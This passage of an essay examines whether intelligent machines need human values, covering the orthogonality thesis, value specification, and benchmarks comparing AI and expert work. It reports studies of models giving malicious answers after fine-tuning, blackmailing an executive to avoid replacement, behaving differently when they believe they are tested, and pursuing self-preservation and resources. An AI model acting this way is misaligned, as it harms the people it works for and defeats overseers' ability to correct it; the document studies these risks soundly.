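Sceptics can correctly reply that thinking also requires judgements of relevance and evidence, which a list of final goals doesn't supply. But those judgements don't have to come from human needs. A paperclip maker that trusted bad evidence about the price of steel would make fewer paperclips, so its own goal gives it a reason to care about accuracy. Bostrom generalised this into a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, including staying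 in existence, keeping their goals, improving their knowledge and acquiring resources.

To deal with people, such a machine would also need to know what they value, but it could know this without sharing those values. A con artist, for example, may know how much a widow misses her husband and use that to steal her money.

### Would an intelligent machine question its goal?

In 2022 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that "intelligence" changes its meaning in the argument that AI may wipe out humanity. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that machines will become superintelligent and escape our control. They thought the claim about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence,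 the ability to pursue whatever goal one has been given. So either the word means the same thing in both premises and at least one of them is false, or its meaning changes and the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon were right that people reconsider their goals. A man who has spent twenty years trying to become head of his firm may ask whether he still wants the job. Intelligence helps him answer, but he does so by considering other things he cares about, such as his children or his health. A machine whose only final goal was paperclips could study moral philosophy and fully understand why people think its goal is worthless. But giving up the goal would mean fewer paperclips, so by the machine's own standards it would be a mistake. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in his reply to Müller and Cannon, also concluded that they had not refuted the argument they attacked.

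Even if Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds, it helps the sceptic very little. Refusing to call a machine "intelligent" because it never questions its goal does not make it any worse at chess or fraud. They themselves accepted that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in 2017 that a goal as complicated as a human one is too complicated to write down, so a machine would have to learn it. It would then have to reason about what the goal really is, and he thought a very intelligent reasoner would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of others. Its reasoning might therefore be ethical. This is possible, but a learner, like a con artist, can get better at working out what others want without being motivated by it.

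Experiments with language models suggest that, in practice, capabilities and values are not quite as independent as Bostrom's axes imply. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further, using only 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model had apparently connected one kind of bad behaviour with many others, as people do when they infer bad character from one act.

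This is evidence that a developer can't choose a trained model's values one by one. It is a weak objection to the thesis itself, because small changes to the same network's weights could make it either helpful or malicious, and it could write fluently in both cases.

### The mother in the burning building

Many researchers who worry about dangerous AI agree with the sceptics that human values are intricate. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2007 essay, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", he imagined a device that makes any outcome you specify come true. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. You cannot explain "save my mother" to the device, so you ask for her to be far from the centre of the building as quickly as possible. The device grants the wish by making the gas main explode, which kills her and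 throws her body clear of the building.

You can add that she must be alive, but she may then survive with terrible injuries. If you rule out injuries, the device may rescue her and leave a baby behind. Each repair brings in something else you care about, and Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He also thought that leaving out one small part could ruin the result. In "Value is Fragile" (2009) he considered a future whose designers had included everything people value except their dislike of boredom. Its inhabitants might repeat one excellent experience forever.

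Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave a simpler case with numbers, based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice programs a broom to fill a cauldron and gives it 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and is 99% sure that it's full. If another bucket would make it 99.9% sure, pouring it gains 0.009 points on average, so the broom keeps pouring. The apprentice could take away 10 points for flooding the workshop. If another bucket has a 1% chance of causing a flood, pouring it now loses 0.1 points on average, which is more than it gains, so the broom stops. But Soares also added 0.2 points if the result is funny, took away 1,000 if somebody dies, and said there was a whole lot more to include.

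A machine whose objective omits something people value can do damage by trading it away for something else. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hours to divide between producing results and checking them, and the value of its work is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split is worth 50 × 50 = 2,500. A machine rewarded only for producing results will spend all 100 hours on that, and the work will be worth 100 × 0 = 0. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general version. If resources are limited and the machine's objective omits some of the things people care about, then under fairly broad conditions, pursuing the objective far enough leaves people worse off than when the machine started.

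McDowell or Dreyfus could have written much of this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something very close to the premise that nobody can tell a machine what matters, at least for written rules. Sceptics infer from this premise that the machine will not be capable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares infer that it may be very capable and pursue something else.

They can both be partly right, because "performing well" is ambiguous. The apprentice would say his broom performed badly, since he wanted a full cauldron and a dry floor. If nobody can specify what people want, machines may well disappoint us at jobs judged by whether people get what they want. But the broom was extremely good at making sure the cauldron was full, and the apprentice could not stop it. A machine can beat people in a contest for water, money or control of a computer network even if they would approve of none of its goals.

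### Did GPT-4 change the argument?

You can ask a language model whether an exploding gas main was what you meant, which you could not do with the device in the burning building. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in an essay on the forum LessWrong that this counts against some of the earlier fears. If you describe a flooded workshop or a mother thrown from a building to GPT-4, it will classify the outcome as bad and usually give a reason. It does this about as well as a person would in ordinary cases. So people now have something like the function that Soares's apprentice could not write, and anyone can question it and a programmer can connect it to another system.

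Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had presented it as hard to specify an adequate measure of what people value, and that this had turned out to be easier than they suggested. He did not say that they had predicted an intelligent machine would fail to understand human values, or that the problem of making AI safe was solved.

Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into a machine's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that he had always been talking about preferences. He later added a note to the essay about wishes, protesting that people were misrepresenting it. MIRI's publications from before GPT-4 offer good support for his account. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, wrote a 2013 essay titled "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". In a 2015 paper on value learning, Soares warned that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would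 not necessarily act on them.

The same paper also supports Barnett. Soares spent much of it on how a machine could learn what to value from labelled examples, and how it might notice that the examples were ambiguous and ask its operators. This strongly suggests that supplying the measure was part of the difficulty. It seems fair to say that MIRI described two problems, specifying what people value and making a machine pursue it, and that language models have greatly reduced the first.

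Language models have not removed the problem of giving a machine a reliable measure of what people value. The measure has to stay accurate when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest, and Gao and colleagues found that a learned measure can keep rising while what it is meant to track gets worse. GPT-4's assessment of a flooded workshop is reliable because people have written a great deal about floods, but nobody has written about most of the outcomes that a very inventive machine might bring about.

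Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine that can tell what people value will act accordingly, but their dispute hardly matters to the sceptical argument. Both agree that a machine can learn to tell what people value well enough to answer questions about it, which many sceptics had thought impossible without living a human life.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a machine that outperforms people probably will not share their values, because training does not reliably instil the goal the trainers intend. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and they consume it even though they know why the taste evolved. The comparison shows that training can go wrong in this way, but it is hard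 to judge from one example how often it will. Developers can also watch and correct their models during training, which evolution could not do.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the company's reasons, in the hope that the models will come to hold good values and use their own judgement in cases nobody foresaw. This approach fits Polanyi's view that rules cannot guarantee their own sensible application. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it is trying to instil values in the models' preferences as well as their knowledge.

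An experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 shows that a model can recognise a human value without acting on it. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one version, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

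These models are old now, and a contrived story is a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The models behaved badly despite understanding people well enough to pick out, from a pile of office email, the one fact that the executive would do almost anything to keep from his wife.

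## What have machines achieved on work that calls for judgement, and what do experts expect?

The performance inference is a prediction about results, so the obvious test is to compare machines' work with people's. The first step is to decide which work to compare.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that this decision is itself a value judgement. Because "intelligence" is a thick concept, people who define or measure it must decide which behaviour is worth having. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as looking after one's own parents. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman would test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak would test whether it can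 go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A machine might pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, and no measurement would settle which test matters more.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman summarised this pattern in a single factor, called g. Critics object that the pattern does not prove a single ability causes it. If g is treated only as a convenient summary, it still depends, like any summary, on which tests are included and how much each counts. Suppose a machine scores 98 in mathematics and 10 in research, and a scientist scores 50 and 60. The machine has the higher average only if mathematics counts for more than about 51% of the total.

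So there is no neutral answer to whether machines have outperformed people in general. But the score on a particular test isn't a matter of opinion, and a machine that beat people on every test anybody cared about would have outperformed them however the tests were weighted. Sceptics therefore need to name some work at which machines will keep doing worse than people. The natural candidate is work whose quality only people can judge.

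### Predictions with a ten-year limit

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. By 1968 no computer had done any of the first three things.

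Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted a computer would. Dreyfus was right to doubt their date, and after losing to Mac Hack he protested that he had never said a computer would not play chess. The chess master David Levy made a more precise forecast in 1968, when he bet McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and lost to a program called Deep Thought in 1989.

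We can date the chess prediction to the day because the rules of chess determine who has won. It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true, because people disagree about which theorems are important and what counts as discovering one. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had defeated mathematicians for about sixty years, but a mathematician had come up with the conjecture. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach, one by a music professor in Bach's style, and one by David Cope's program EMI. They took the program's piece for Bach and the professor's for the program's, but fooling an audience doesn't show that critics would find value in the music.

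### When a program can mark the answers

Machines have recently done extremely well on some hard tests of this kind. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from earlier in 2026, reports scores of 35.4% for that model and 22.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the new model.

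Some of this improvement may come from corrections to the benchmark, since a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. The earlier scores fit a set of 48 problems, as 17 out of 48 is 35.4%. In June Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems in the whole benchmark. Even so, when a model solves nearly all the corrected set, later models have very little room to improve on it.

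ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the sceptics' concerns. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best model scored below 1%. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that Astra achieved this score in September with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every model. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

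The same model gained 37 points from a change in the surrounding software, so a low score can understate what a model could do. The result also makes it hard to claim that machines always need someone to tell them what matters in a new situation. But a designer had already given each game a goal, and the game confirmed when the player had reached it, while researchers deciding whether a question is worth another month of work get no such confirmation.

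### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that sort of decision. They took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

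The reviewers gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other paper 1, a strong rejection. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computers that kept crashing. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature surveys and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the tests failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting a change from the model's internal workings, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

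The agents also had criticism from AI reviewers, who read the drafts and found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, including the worst ones. But the AI reviewers listed the worst faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. When a criticism undermined the whole study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

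This is good evidence for the value premise, because in the same project the agents succeeded at the engineering but failed at deciding what their evidence was worth. But the study is very small. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have released several stronger models since then, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

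Kirgis and colleagues explain why ordinary peer review would have been a worse test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This inconsistency helps anyone who submits a lot of weak work. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. In 2025, reviewers for a conference workshop scored one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold, but we can infer little from this about how often such a system does good research.

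### Changing people's minds

Success in persuasion also depends on how people respond, but there the machines did better than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the human persuaders did.

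Coaching from the AI that had beaten them helped the debaters only a little. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, the AI answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

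In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but it was still larger than the human persuaders'.

Sceptics who expect machines to lag wherever people decide the result have to explain the AI's win. They can fairly say that it won by supplying more claims, and that a persuader doesn't need to judge well whether a policy is wise. The change in a rating is also as easy to score as a game of chess. Success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that machines have judgement themselves, though it is good evidence that they can influence human judgement.

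### A day at the office

The best-known test of AI models on professional work is GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built at OpenAI from the work of 44 occupations (*GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, and experts compare a model's work on each task with a professional's. The full set has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and most of the finished pieces are documents, slides or spreadsheets (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

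Progress has been fast. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of the comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that by September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals in nearly half. OpenAI gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Counting ties raises the models' scores a little. If 20% of comparisons were ties and the rest were split evenly, the model would score 60%. Still, the experts preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's only about 15% of the time.

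The newest results are harder to compare with human performance. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test based on longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. But this does not show how either model would compare with a consultant. New models also do not always improve on older ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on office work using its own adaptation of GDPval. It found that GPT-6 Astra, which had done almost perfectly on research mathematics, scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took only 24 turns per task,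 compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that GDPval gives the model every detail it needs, though finding those details is a large part of most jobs. It added that the human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a sample of tasks. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, the alternative that SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. Its tasks cover eleven fields and have a default time limit of eight hours. In the finance tasks, which involve a fictional purchase of a snack company, a model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, and no model completed any of the legal tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

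Dreyfus would have recognised the difficulty of judging whether a file about a supplier's illness is relevant to the price of a snack company. But poor judgement of relevance is only one possible cause of such scores. If a task has 20 essential steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the task only 12% of the time. Safety filters also stopped some models from doing parts of the work in biology and computer security. The 12% figure also doesn't show how models compare with people, who would fail some of these assignments too.

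### Poems and research ideas

Judgements of machine-written literature depend heavily on who reads it. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by GPT-3.5. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was human or machine-written 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and other readers rated the imitations more highly than the real poems. Most of the readers did not read poetry regularly, and Porter and Machery suggested that they preferred the machine's poems because they were easier to understand.

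In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked graduates of creative writing programmes and several language models to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of award-winning authors. When the models were given only instructions and examples, expert readers who did not know the source of each passage strongly preferred the human writing. The researchers then trained a model further on the collected works of individual authors, and the experts preferred its passages for both style and quality.

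This undermines the idea that good prose is beyond a machine because only people can judge it. The original models evidently fell short because they lacked the right training, not because they lacked human needs. But the models were imitating styles that human authors had already invented. A novelist also has to decide what is worth writing 300 pages about, and a 450-word imitation does not test that.

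There is similar evidence about taste in research. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 specialists in language technology write or review proposals for research projects. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the specialists', by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The next year Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. The machine's ideas had sounded more promising as proposals, but after reviewers saw the results, they lowered their ratings of those ideas much more than their ratings of the human ones. On several measures the human ideas came out ahead.

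Training can improve this too. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to predict which of two research ideas would work better in experiments. The specialists were right 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while a model trained on the results of earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time. Language models without this training did no better than chance on the researchers' larger test. So a machine can learn one part of research taste, a sense of which ideas will work, from the results of past research. But whether an idea is worth trying also depends on why anyone would want the result.

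### Is judgement what holds machines back?

If human thinking were too value-laden to mechanise, machines should do better on tests that a program can mark than on work that people judge. The results fit this only in part. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks in GDPval, which people judge, but solved only 35.4% of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, which a program marks. This does not refute the sceptics, because the tests differ too much in difficulty to show which kind of work suits machines better. A Tier 4 problem can take a specialist weeks, while most GDPval tasks take a professional a few hours or days.

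Kirgis and colleagues' study offers the better comparison because it covers both skills within one project, and there judgement clearly lagged behind engineering. The reason may be training. Developers can give a model millions of attempts at problems with checkable answers, while expert opinions on whole research projects are scarce and slow to collect. The studies of prose and of research ideas suggest that machines improve quickly when they get suitable examples. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI reviewers as another possible source of training. The reviewers in their study kept rejecting the agents' papers, and if those reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train agents to satisfy them. But neither paper was any good, so nobody can yet tell whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

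The results also depend on how carefully the judges look. Machines did best with people who read a few poems or chatted for a quarter of an hour, and worst with researchers who had spent months on the question. Part of the machines' apparent success at work that people judge may therefore come from producing things that look good at first. This can't explain all of it, because the experts in GDPval and the expert readers of fiction knew their subjects well.

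The gap has nearly closed on short tasks that somebody else has defined, at least by GDPval's measure. For open-ended research, there are only a few careful measurements, and hardly any follow progress over time. The sceptics' case will be much stronger if developers train later models on expert judgements of research and the models' engineering keeps improving, but expert reviewers still give them 1 or 2 out of 6.

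### What the forecasters expect

Experts disagree about when machines will outperform people, and their answers depend on how the question is framed. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116, although an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. Grace and her colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage people have simply because they are human, such as being acceptable as jurors, so Weizenbaum's objection to machine judges could not affect the answers.

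Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Simon and Newell were too optimistic, but participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with excellent forecasting records gave it a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

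Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is among the optimists. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he wrote that AI able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. His list closely resembles Simon and Newell's. OpenAI now says that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing mathematical problems. Studies of short poems and passages are encouraging, but they are far from proving that AI can write extremely good novels.

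Most of the best-known doubters raise technical objections rather than objections about values. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that models trained mainly on text cannot understand the physical world or plan well in it, but he expects other designs to surpass people eventually. The psychologist Gary Marcus is more concerned with reliability, because networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. The philosopher Toby Ord has stressed the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, in which a model may work on a problem for hours and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is very little information for so much computing.

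Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of Kirgis's co-authors, gave another reason in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance on many tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment is only slight evidence against the second prediction, because giving up a few pence from a bonus is a very small sacrifice.

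Landgrebe and Smith, Fjelland and Jaeger's group base their doubts on human life, needs or the will. They rarely offer dates because they do not think more computing power would help. The closest thing to a short-term forecast based on judgement comes from the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed before sharing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most of those who expected failure blamed a lack of creativity and judgement. They were right about creativity and judgement. However, nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering also expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, and the agents fixed all but one. Many of the collaborators thought a better model, or better software around it, might improve the research too.
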